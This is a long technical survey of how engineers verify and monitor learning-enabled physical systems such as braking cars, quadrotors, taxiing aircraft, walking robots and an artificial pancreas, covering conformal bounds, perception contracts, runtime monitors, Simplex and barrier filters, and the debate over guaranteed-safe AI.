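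Set-based fitting assumes a limit on the measurement noise instead, and keeps every parameter value consistent with the data. Suppose b is a constant and each measurement is within 0.3 m/s² of it. Readings of 5.6, 5.9 and 5.5 then give ranges of 5.3 to 5.9, 5.6 to 6.2, and 5.2 to 5.8. Only values from 5.6 to 5.8 fit all three, so the proof can use 5.6, which gives a gap of 38.4 metres. This guarantee involves no probability, but it fails if the noise is larger than assumed or if b isn't constant. Such a mistake can sometimes be detected from the data, as when a fourth reading of 4.9 leaves no value that fits.

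Conformal prediction assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order in which the cases could have occurred is equally likely. It needs no assumption about the shape of the error or the size of the noise. Suppose engineers record 19 stops and note how far each deceleration fell short of the prediction. For a 90% guarantee, they multiply 0.9 by 20, one more than the number of stops, and take the 18th smallest shortfall. The next stop is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so its shortfall has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 18th. If the 18th shortfall is 0.5 m/s², the rule uses 5.5 m/s² and requires 39.1 metres.

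The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 stops that the engineers might have recorded. A particular set has about an 8% chance of giving a bound that covers fewer than 80% of future stops. Stronger guarantees need more data. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 stops, and a bound that fails at most once in a million stops needs at least 999,999.

A bound on the error at one moment doesn't cover a whole trip. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround, which is to divide the permitted failure probability among the time steps. For a 95% guarantee over 90 steps, this method requires at least 1,799 recorded trips. If engineers instead score each trip by its largest error, they need only 19, but one large error then raises the bound for the entire trip.

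### Why a bound from past data can fail

Nineteen stops on a dry road can't be used to predict braking on ice. The same problem arises when predicting what other road users will do. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density and road visibility among the changes that prevent engineers from simply reusing old calibration data.

The controller can also cause the change. The error bound r determines how the controller acts, the controller's actions determine which states the machine visits, and the model's errors in those states determine how large r needs to be. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a deliberately bad model. A machine must keep its position x at or above 0. The model predicts x′ = u, but the true dynamics are x′ = −(1 + x)u, so the control moves x in the opposite direction from the prediction.

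Suppose the calibration runs start between 0 and 1 and apply u = −1 for one second. Every run is safe because x actually rises, and the model error stays below 6.2 in 90% of runs. With this bound and γ = 1, the barrier condition requires u to be at least 6.2 − x. In the model, such a command pushes the machine away from the boundary with a margin, but in reality it pushes the machine towards the boundary, and every run crosses it within about 0.12 seconds. The commands are more than five times as strong as in the calibration runs, and the model error is at least 12, about twice the bound.

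Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this by changing the controller in stages. At each stage they collect new runs with the current controller, then widen the bound to cover how much the error could grow under the next controller. This requires an estimate of how much the machine's path changes when r changes.

Other drivers also react to the vehicle. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a vehicle that starts keeping larger distances after calibration. The drivers around it then behave differently, so the calibration data no longer describe them. The paper looks for a safety margin at which their behaviour stops shifting.

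A simpler remedy is to finish the controller before testing it on new runs, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does. By its formula, 1,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of such runs are safe. The same arithmetic applies to test miles without a death, and it has the same problem when the controller changes.

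### Certified reachability with neural dynamics

Some machines have no usable equations of motion, so a neural network has to predict the next state by itself. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, calculate reachable sets for such networks fast enough to use the results while a robot is working. Their software tracks how each variable depends on the starting state, so the sets grow less than plain boxes would.

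During training, a penalty on wide reachable sets favours networks that are easier to bound. During operation, the planner tries many action sequences, calculates a reachable set for each, and penalises those whose set enters a forbidden area. This discourages such plans but doesn't rule them out. With this method, a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block planned about ten times a second. When tested without reachable sets, the planner put the pusher too close to the block, knocked the block by accident and couldn't recover.

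The largest test had 72 state variables, about seven times as many as the quadrotor certificate described earlier. It modelled six quadrotors that a spring-like force pulled towards the centre of the group. The software took 0.2 seconds to compute bounds on two seconds of flight. On average, its position bounds were 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated flights. However, these bounds cover a short flight from a small set of starting states, while the earlier certificate covers a whole region.

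For a single quadrotor with a learned controller, extending the prediction horizon fivefold made the calculated set infinite in 42% of cases. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced this to 24%.

"Certified" here describes the network's predictions, not the robot's motion. Shen and Chou write that the guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics" and suggest adding a conformal bound on the model error. Even small errors can grow quickly. If each prediction is off by up to 1 cm and the motion enlarges any existing difference by 10% per step, the total error could reach 16 cm after 10 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. The conformal bound would have to come from runs with the final planner, for the reason described above.

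### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a specification

No compact equation links a street scene to the pixels a camera records, because the image depends on the light, the weather, the road surface, the lens and everything in view. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that a colour image of only 224 by 224 pixels has about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible values. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, engineers would first have to define which of those images contain a pedestrian. They would have to decide how to classify a person mostly hidden by a parked van, a reflection in a shop window and a life-size photograph on a bus.

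Hsieh treats the camera and the network as a single instrument that measures position. This avoids having to define what counts as a lane marking in an image, which may not be possible to do precisely. The car's distance from the centre of the lane does have a precise value, so engineers can check the instrument's measurement against a survey or a simulator.

Assuming a bound on measurement error works well for lane position or the distance to a known vehicle. It is less suited to detection, because a network that misses a pedestrian gives no distance, so there is no error to bound. A proof that assumes the distance is correct to within 2 metres also assumes that the network detected the pedestrian.

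### Deriving what the cameras must deliver

A perception contract states which outputs are acceptable in each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the real output is one that the contract allows.
- Correctness: whichever allowed output the controller receives, the machine stays within its invariant.

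Engineers can prove correctness without examining any images, and they can work backwards from the proof to find out how accurate the perception must be. Suppose the braking car never exceeds 20 m/s and brakes fully whenever its estimated gap is below 40 metres. At top speed it must brake if the true gap is below 36.0 metres. The proof therefore holds if the estimate is never more than 4.0 metres too high. An estimate that is too low causes unnecessary braking but not a crash. At 10 m/s the car needs only 9.7 metres, so the estimate could be 30 metres too high without danger.

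*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of derivation for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the correct direction. The software models the controller and the aircraft, allows the network to output anything, and finds every sequence that ends in a violation of these limits. It then works backwards to find which outputs must be ruled out to keep the aircraft safe, and rules out no others.

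In the coarsest version, position and heading each have three ranges, so the network has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is well to the right and turned further right, three of the nine are acceptable, including one that wrongly places it in the centre. That error does no harm because all three outputs make the controller steer left. With 303 possible outputs, the model of the aircraft and controller had 92,709 states, and the software took 82 seconds on a laptop to derive an assumption with 301 states from it. An industrial partner was using the derived conditions to help write requirements for the network.

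The derivation doesn't show that the network meets those requirements, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove this formally. They estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated how often it would break a stricter version of the assumption, which a computer can check without knowing the aircraft's true position. For both networks they tried, the probability of at least one violation approached 1 as the journey got longer.

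Conformance is therefore usually shown by experiment. Miao and colleagues simulated cars that used two standard vision networks to follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. Their method infers the range of true states that could have produced each network output, then controls the car as if the most dangerous of them were real. It kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to incomplete conformance, because they had learned the contract from data and it didn't fully cover the network's errors.

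*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) combines a proof about a probabilistic model of the vision system with a separate statistical check of that model in the place where the machine will operate. The resulting guarantee accounts for the chance that the model may not match how the vision system behaves there.

### Combining measured camera errors with a reachability proof

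A single error bound for all situations is often too loose, because perception is much worse in some places than in others. Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and give each its own conformal bound. They score each recorded trip by its largest perception error in each region. The regions share a total failure probability of 5%, and an optimisation program chooses their boundaries. Ordinary reachability software then calculates the sets of states the machine could reach, treating the bounds as worst-case noise. This guarantees that, with at least 95% probability, the machine's true state stays inside those sets for the whole run.

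They first tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps and kept half of them for testing.

| Method | Total width of the reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version with bounds that vary over time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
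| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

Seven regions made the sets 21% narrower than the best competing method's but took five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were much wider than the competitor's. The network had trained on sharp images, but the calibration runs included blurred ones, so the test doesn't show whether the guarantee would still hold if the images became blurred after calibration.

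The second test was closer to a real vehicle. A one-tenth-scale racing car took a corner using laser range readings, which were least reliable near the corner. Over five seconds, the regional bounds proved that the car stayed about 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm for the best competing method. Each calculation took about 200 hours. The proof relied on known equations of motion that ignore tyre slip, so only the perception error was treated statistically.

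### Image generators in place of a camera

Another approach replaces the camera with a network that generates the image the camera would record from the system's state. Connected together, this generator, the perception network and the controller form one large network that turns a state into an action. Existing verifiers can then analyse this combined network together with the equations of motion.

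Earlier studies used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. These generators vary their images with random numbers that have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of those numbers doesn't correspond to any particular driving conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the random numbers with the height of the sun, and its proof covers every height from the horizon to directly overhead. In colour images, its generator reproduced the structure of the scene better than the earlier one, scoring 0.82 against 0.49 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It has about 29,000 parameters, while the earlier generator has 3.9 million.

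The task was emergency braking before a stationary obstacle, from up to 60 metres away and at speeds of up to 30 m/s. The controller acted 20 times a second on 32-by-32-pixel images. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove that the car always stops in time from each one.

| Images and generator | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
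| Greyscale, adversarial network | Earlier (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, adversarial network | New (2026) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, sun-height model | New (2026) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A cell counts as unsafe if simulation finds even one crash starting from it. The number of unsafe cells is high mostly because full braking in this model gives only 7.9 m/s², which is too weak to prevent a crash from about 32% of the starting states, whatever the controller does. In the colour test, the software had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and the researchers estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

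These results are exact for the generator's images. Akinwande and colleagues trained the generator in a driving simulator and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. The colour test varies only the height of the sun, so the proof doesn't cover rain, fog or a dirty lens.

They also had to use a simpler perception network, which was easier to verify than the one released with the colour benchmark. In ten GPU-hours, the software proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with one of the released type and size. The simpler network's distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for the larger one. For now, engineers may have to accept less accurate perception to get a proof.

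## Checking decisions and models while the system runs

A machine can safely use a large, unverified learned policy if a small verified program checks each action before it takes effect. The braking rule works this way because its proof holds for any action the driving policy outputs. But a proof done before the journey can't show that the brakes still match the model, so engineers also need software that compares the two while the car is moving. The designs below differ in what they check and how they respond.

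| Design | What it uses | What it decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex monitors | The last two measured states and the proposed action | Whether they fit the verified model; if not, a fallback takes over | The machine departs from the model by more than the engineers assumed |
| Simplex | The current state | Which of two controllers is in charge | The switch comes too late for the simple controller to recover |
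| Barrier filter | The current state and the proposed action | The permitted action closest to the proposed one | No action satisfies every constraint |

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks every step of the machine against the verified model, so that a fallback can start while the invariant still holds. Monitoring only the safety condition would detect a problem after the car had passed the point m and hit the lorry. Monitoring only the invariant can also be too late, because the proof no longer applies once the car has too little room to stop.

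The check asks whether any run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. In differential dynamic logic, this is a statement of the form ⟨decide; drive⟩(the state equals the new measurement). A car's computer could not search through all the runs in a tenth of a second. The prover KeYmaera X therefore removes the program statements in advance, leaving only arithmetic. For the braking car, the part about motion would be

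v⁺ = v + at,  x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2,  v⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ T

where x⁺ and v⁺ are the new position and speed. The part about decisions requires either full braking or enough room for the chosen acceleration. During the journey, the computer only has to put measured numbers into these formulas.

KeYmaera X also produces a proof that the formulas are correct. The formulas are short. The one that checks a cruise control's decisions contains 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and the one for a ground robot avoiding obstacles contains 108. Their length depends on the verified model, so it would be the same even if the policy had billions of parameters.

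ModelPlex can generate three kinds of monitor:

- A controller monitor checks an action before the machine carries it out.
- A model monitor checks afterwards whether the machine moved as the model allows.
- A prediction monitor checks whether the action would keep the machine safe until the next decision even if the motion departed from the model by a stated amount.

Real cars don't match the equations exactly, so engineers add limits on sensor error and disturbance to the model. The monitor then accepts a measurement if some disturbance within those limits could explain it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines that can measure only part of their state.

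A programmer could still make a mistake when turning a correct formula into code. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) ruled out such mistakes by using three provers to extend the guarantee from the model to the program the machine runs. They tested the resulting controllers and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical model matches the real system, which the monitors check during operation.

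### A bad decision and a wrong model

Mitsch and Platzer show the difference between these two problems with a simulated water tank. The water level must not rise above 1, and a controller sets the flow every two seconds. The verified rule lets the level rise by at most (1 − x)/2 per second, where x is the current level, so that the tank can't overflow before the next decision.

Four seconds into the simulation, the controller issued a command for too much inflow. The controller monitor rejected the command before it had any physical effect, and the fallback drained the tank.

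After 12 seconds, the controller made an acceptable request, but an unexplained extra inflow began to raise the level by 0.05 per second. The controller monitor could not detect this because the decision was correct. Two seconds later, the model monitor detected that the level was higher than the model allowed, and the fallback drained the tank again. The tank did not overflow, because the disturbance was small and the controller had already reduced the inflow.

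The same disturbance could have caused an overflow if the controller had raised the level as fast as the rule allowed. At a level of 0.6, the rule permits a rise of 0.2 per second, which takes the tank to exactly 1.0 after two seconds. With the extra 0.05 per second from the disturbance, it reaches 1.1. The model monitor would detect the difference only after the water had spilled.

A prediction monitor avoids this if the engineers know that the extra inflow cannot exceed 0.05 per second. It would limit the requested rise to 0.15 per second, so the tank's level could not pass 1.0 even with the maximum extra inflow. Mitsch and Platzer stress that some limit on the machine's departure from its model is necessary, because no controller can guarantee safety if that departure can be of any size between measurements.

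The fallback is also less reliable when the model is wrong. Replacing a bad decision with full braking works if the brakes perform as modelled. If weak brakes caused the alarm, full braking won't work as the proof assumed. The alarm is still useful, because engineers can tell from frequent alarms that they need to revise the model.

### Switching to a simple controller

Simplex is a software design that pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and the simple one takes over when the machine gets too close to its safety limits. Platzer compares ModelPlex monitors to the ones in Simplex, but points out that ModelPlex monitors check the physical model as well as the controller.

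In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) use the Simplex design for a robot that keeps learning after it leaves the simulator. They call the learning controller the student and the simple one the teacher. The student's action is the sum of a learned part and a fixed formula based on a simplified physics model. A coordinator decides which controller controls the robot.

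The coordinator reduces the robot's state to a single number, sᵀPs. The vector s lists how far each quantity, such as height or speed, is from its target, and the matrix P weights each combination of deviations. Software chooses P so that every state with a value of 1 or less satisfies all the safety limits. On a four-legged robot, the teacher took over when the value reached 0.65 and kept control for ten steps.

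The teacher uses the physics at the robot's current state to calculate a controller that moves the robot towards a point nearer the centre of the safe region. A theorem states that a measure of the distance to that point shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step and that the robot stays in the safe region on the way. If the measure shrank by 20% per step, about 11% of it would remain after ten steps. The teacher also replaces unsafe actions in the student's training data with its own.

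Cao and colleagues tested the design on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with friction outside the range used in training. The system stayed in the safe region in every run they show, even when the student had trained on the new friction for only two episodes. The student left the region when it learned without a teacher, as did the original policy without further learning.

The four-legged robot's original policy, trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, broke the safety limits when the researchers asked the real robot to walk at 0.35 m/s. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits in its first 15-second episode and in the later ones shown. After 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, the researchers switched the teacher off and report that the student walked safely alone.

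These are few runs, so the claim of "lifetime safety" rests mainly on the theorem, which needs several things to be true:

- The error in the teacher's physics model must change only slowly from one state to another. As stated, this condition doesn't limit the size of the error. A constant push satisfies it, yet would move a robot that is exactly at the target, so the theorem also needs the error to be zero there.
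- The student must not carry the robot from below the threshold to outside the safe region in a single step, because the coordinator would have no chance to react.
- The software that calculates the teacher's controller must find a correct solution in time. It usually took 0.01 to 0.04 seconds and ran continuously in the background. Cao and colleagues found the MATLAB version more reliable, but used a Python version on the robot because exchanging data with MATLAB caused delays.

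The last condition means that the trusted part of this system includes a numerical solver as well as a simple control formula.

### Filtering an action with a barrier function

A barrier filter takes the action chosen by the policy and changes it as little as possible. If the policy outputs an action u₀, the filter computes the action u that minimises |u − u₀|² while satisfying the barrier condition h′ ≥ −γh. For a tool at distance h from a boundary, this limits the approach speed to γh.

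With γ = 2 per second and 3 mm left, the limit is 6 mm/s. If the tool could move towards the boundary up to 1 mm/s faster than the model predicts, the filter has to lower the limit to 5 mm/s. It then reduces a request for 8 mm/s to 5 mm/s and leaves a request for 4 mm/s unchanged. It also doesn't change any movement parallel to the boundary.

A larger γ lets the system approach the boundary faster but requires harder braking near it. If engineers choose γ without considering delay and motor strength, the condition can look safe in the design but be impossible for the real system to satisfy.

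### When the filter has no safe answer

Like the skull-base robot's original walls, this filter is safe only if it updates often enough. At 6 mm/s, holding a command for more than half a second would carry the tool through the boundary. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses a version of the condition for machines that act in steps, which allows each step to use up only part of the remaining margin.

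Commands may also take time to reach the motor. Suppose the delay is 0.2 seconds and the tool is 3 mm from the boundary, approaching it at 6 mm/s. By the time a new command takes effect, the tool will be 1.8 mm away, so the correct speed limit is 3.6 mm/s. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) therefore applies the filter to the predicted state instead of the measured one. The prediction comes from a model, so the filter also needs a margin for prediction error.

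Weak actuators cause a different problem, because a car's software controls acceleration, not speed, and the car can't slow down instantly. With γ = 2, the limit would let a car drive at 20 m/s until it was 10 metres from the lorry. Staying within the limit from there would require a deceleration of γv, or 40 m/s², but the brakes can provide only 6 m/s². Engineers could reduce γ to 0.3, which would lower the deceleration needed to 6 m/s². The car would then need a gap of 66.7 metres at 20 m/s, twice its stopping distance.

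The invariant from the braking proof, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), avoids this waste because it includes braking strength. For more complicated machines, engineers build a chain of extra barrier conditions that connects the distance to the quantity the motors control. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* instead describes barriers that depend on both the state and the control input, so actuator limits become part of the condition.

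Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid the lorry, but at no more than 3 m/s² to keep a van from hitting it from behind. The filter then has no permitted action. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives a certificate that the filter will always have a permitted action within a stated region. The certificate applies only to systems that have linear equations of motion and start in that region.

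Sometimes no safe action is left. If a lorry pulls out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car hits the lorry at 12.6 m/s even with full braking at 6 m/s². The filter's equations then have no solution, so engineers must decide beforehand what the software should do. Braking fully would reduce the harm, but the safety guarantee no longer applies.

### Detecting a hidden fault in an artificial pancreas

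Engineers can also fit a physics-learning model repeatedly during operation and treat a change in its constants as a sign of a fault. In *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns*, Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023) tried this on a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that measures the glucose of a person with diabetes and pumps insulin automatically.

They simulated a cartridge fault that they attribute to the Medtronic 670G insulin pump. The faulty cartridge holds back some of the insulin and releases it later, while the pump's log shows nothing unusual. The patient notices high glucose and may take an extra dose. When the delayed insulin arrives as well, glucose can fall dangerously low.

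The physics model has three equations, covering insulin in the blood, insulin in the tissues and glucose. Of these quantities, only glucose can be measured. A neural network whose connections follow the equations learns the equations' seven coefficients from records of glucose, insulin doses and meals. The software then calculates a score based on the largest relative change in any coefficient. Maity and colleagues used six fault-free runs to fit the normal coefficients and another six to set the normal range for the score, which was −0.0216 to 0.0376.

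The tests covered ten fault cases, with between 20% and 80% of the insulin blocked. In five of them, the patient also reported a "phantom meal" that never took place, to get more insulin from the pump. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.58. Even the lowest was about seven times the upper limit of the normal range, so the method flagged all ten cases.

Maity and colleagues write that glucose stayed above the safety limit of 70 mg/dl in all ten cases, which would mean that the method detected faults an ordinary glucose alarm would miss. However, one of their figure captions describes a phantom-meal case that broke the safety requirement, so the evidence of early warning is clearest for the cartridge fault.

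This kind of detection only needs each coefficient to stay stable in normal use and change when something goes wrong. The coefficient doesn't have to equal the true physical value, as it would for measuring friction. But a patient's response to insulin also changes with illness and exercise, and the alarm doesn't identify the cause.

The experiment does not show how reliable the method would be in daily use. It used a simulator, and the results include neither a false-alarm rate nor how long detection would take. All ten fault cases used 7.5 units of insulin and a 20-gram meal, but none of the fault-free runs used that combination. A fault-free run with the same dose and meal would have shown whether the cartridge alone caused the high scores.

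### Can monitors close the gap between model and world?

Some researchers want to extend this combination of model, proof and monitor to much more general AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that every system with high safety stakes should have a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification according to that model.

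In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Even with perfect equations, engineers would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and getting these is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. Dickson therefore expects guarantees only about rough approximations of real behaviour, over short periods.

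One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a broken transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

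Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They accept that a guarantee is relative to the world model, but argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also want the model, or the parts that matter, to be checkable during operation. In their driving example, monitors check whether the assumptions still hold and, if they don't, start a backup system with a simpler safety goal and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

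Model error accumulates over time. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof over n steps supports a safety probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million and ten decisions per second, this bound is about 96.5% after one hour and 70% after ten hours. The true probability may be much higher than the proof can show, since a model error doesn't always cause an accident.

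Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gave a different answer in a comment on Dickson's essay. He said engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that can be proven safe. The braking rule supports this to some extent, since its proof needs only a few facts about the car and the obstacle. It supports his claim less for threats such as harmful DNA or misinformation, where Dickson argues that nobody can yet model the relevant consequences.

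The two sides disagree less about vehicles than the argument suggests. Dickson expects proofs generated while a vehicle drives, based on its approximate model, to help prevent accidents but not to guarantee that it will never crash. ModelPlex makes that limit more precise. The safety theorem covers what the car has just done if the measurements fit the model. Otherwise, the software can at least detect that the theorem may no longer apply.

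However, a monitor can test only assumptions that affect its measurements. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the car's speed and position still fit the equations, so the model monitor raises no alarm. Detecting the mistake would take a second sensor or other independent evidence of the pedestrian.

An alarm can also come too late. Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s² in the model, but only at 3 m/s² on a wet road. While the car accelerates gently, its motion fits the model because the road still provides enough grip. The car starts to brake fully at 20 m/s, 36 metres from the lorry. After 0.1 seconds its speed is 19.7 m/s instead of the predicted 19.4, and the monitor raises an alarm. By then the car needs almost 65 metres to stop and has only 34. It is already braking as hard as it can, and it hits the lorry at 13.6 m/s.

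To prevent this crash, the car needs either an earlier measurement of the road's grip or a rule that assumes poor grip from the start. A rule that assumes braking at 3 m/s² would require a gap of 70 metres instead of 36, even on a dry road, and would still be unsafe on ice that allowed only 1 m/s².

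## What a physical model and a proof explain, and to whom

A safety proof can explain why an action was safe, but methods for explaining why a learned policy selected that action give less certain results. People also find it hard to judge what a formal specification guarantees, even when they read it in plain English.

### Using the proof itself as an explanation

Mitsch argues in *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) that engineers who verify a machine already produce much of the material needed to explain it. These explanations are intended mainly for certification authorities, who decide whether the machine is fit to operate.

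Contracts show who is responsible for what. Each contract lists what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. In the braking car, the perception software could guarantee that the lorry is no closer than reported, and the brakes could guarantee a deceleration of 6 m/s². The controller guarantees that the car stops in time if both hold. After a crash, an investigator can check which guarantee failed.

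Mitsch notes that designers have considerable freedom in dividing this responsibility. A proof can show that different divisions are safe, but not which of them is fair. Suppose the brakes achieve a deceleration of only 5.5 m/s². If the contract requires 6, the brakes are at fault. If it requires 5, the brakes meet it, and the controller has to leave a longer gap.

Invariants explain why the machine stays safe. For example, the invariant "the car always has room to stop" holds for every journey in the model, and engineers can draw it as a region on a graph of speed against distance. When other people's actions matter, the proof may also contain a strategy for responding to them. In one aircraft example, the strategy is to climb with at least a certain acceleration whenever the other aircraft is in a particular region.

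Different readers need different amounts of detail. A model with symbols for braking strength and reaction time shows the general argument, while the same model with numbers filled in shows how it applies to a particular car. KeYmaera X can display an induction proof as a single step or expand it down to the basic axioms. The complete proof may have millions of steps, so it is mainly useful to software that checks it.

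Monitors connect the model and the proof to the real machine, which refining the model cannot do. Their records can show which parts of the model a set of test drives covered, or whether a simulator resembles the road. They can also reveal gradual wear. If measured braking falls from 6.4 to 6.1 m/s² over a year, every journey still fits a model that assumes at least 6 m/s², but the trend is a good reason to service the brakes.

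The paper doesn't test any of these explanations on people, and Mitsch says the best way to present them is still an open question. Mitsch also warns that a proof can succeed for the wrong reasons, as it did for the faulty braking controller.

### One braking decision, three explanations

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 35.5 metres from the stopped lorry, and its learned policy selects an acceleration of 1 m/s². The less cautious braking rule requires a gap of at least 35.7 metres for that acceleration, so the software rejects it and brakes fully. A van then runs into the back of the car, and three people want to know why the car braked.

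- **Passenger:** "A lorry had stopped ahead. Speeding up would have left too little room to stop, so the car braked hard."
- **Engineer:** "The request needed 35.7 metres, given a 0.1-second control cycle and braking at 6 m/s². The gap was 35.5 metres, so the rule substituted full braking, which stops the car 2.2 metres from the lorry."
- **Investigator:** "Full braking was the only fallback in the design. Coasting until the next decision needed only 35.3 metres, so it would also have kept the car clear of the lorry. The policy requested acceleration towards a stopped lorry, and we don't yet know why."

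| Part of the explanation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Full braking keeps the car clear of the lorry | The proof, if its assumptions hold |
| Coasting for 0.1 seconds would also have been safe for the lorry ahead | The proof, because the rule permits it |
| Speeding up would have left too little room | The equations of motion, but not the proof |
| The gap was 35.5 metres and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² | Sensor records and brake tests |
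| Full braking was the only fallback | The design documents |
| The policy requested acceleration | The car's log, which doesn't give the reason |

The proof shows that every action the rule permits is safe, but not that the actions it rejects are dangerous. In this case the equations show that accelerating would be dangerous, because after 0.1 seconds the car would have 33.5 metres left and need 33.7.

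But the more cautious version of the rule would also brake at 35.9 metres if the policy had only selected coasting, which was safe. The explanation to the passenger that there was too little room would then be false, even though the proof is valid. The proof also doesn't show whether the van had room to stop, because the model doesn't include the van.

The policy may have made its request because perception classed the lorry as moving, or because training rewarded it for keeping up its speed. The proof can't distinguish these causes. If the policy contains a physics-learning model, the model's constants might help identify the cause, but only if they kept their physical meaning during training.

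### Describing what a network does

Bayani and Mitsch (2020), in *Fanoos*, present software that describes a network's behaviour at whatever level of detail the user wants. A user can ask "When do you...?" or "What do you do when...?", and the software finds the answer in four steps:

1. It divides the possible inputs into boxes and bounds the network's output for each one, as a verifier would.
2. It keeps every box whose outputs could match the question, splitting boxes where it needs more detail.
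3. It describes those boxes with terms from a prepared list, such as "speed high", and gives number ranges where no term fits.
4. If the user wants a more or less abstract answer, it adjusts its settings, for example to use larger or smaller boxes, and tries again.

In the earlier example of the small cruise control, the width of the boxes affects the answer. The cruise control requests more than 1.5 m/s² only when the car is more than 0.5 m/s below its target speed. With boxes 1 m/s wide, the software would keep the whole box from 0 to 1 m/s, because part of it meets that condition. The answer would be "when the car is below its target speed", which is easy to understand but too broad. Boxes half as wide would give the correct limit of 0.5 m/s.

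A formal answer from Fanoos therefore never omits a case, but it may include extra ones. Users can also ask what the network "usually" does, but Fanoos answers these questions from random samples, so it may miss rare behaviour. Terms such as "high" also need care, because if "high" means the top 10% of some recorded data, its meaning changes with the data.

Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on a controller that balances a jointed pole and on a model of computer usage. In more than 130 simulated conversations, the answers generally became simpler or more detailed as requested. When asked for a more abstract answer about the pole, Fanoos typically removed four or five named terms. One of the more detailed answers began with five combined conditions on angles and speeds, which together covered only about 12% of the relevant inputs. No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would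 find such an answer helpful.

This is the only summary discussed here with a formal guarantee about an existing network. However, it describes single decisions, not what the policy achieves over time. It could show that the car's policy requests acceleration whenever perception reports a moving lorry, but not why training produced that behaviour.

### Inferring a policy's goal

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing events over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A car that brakes correctly might satisfy "always at least 2 metres from the lorry, and eventually stationary". Some researchers try to find a formula like this that describes a learned policy's goal.

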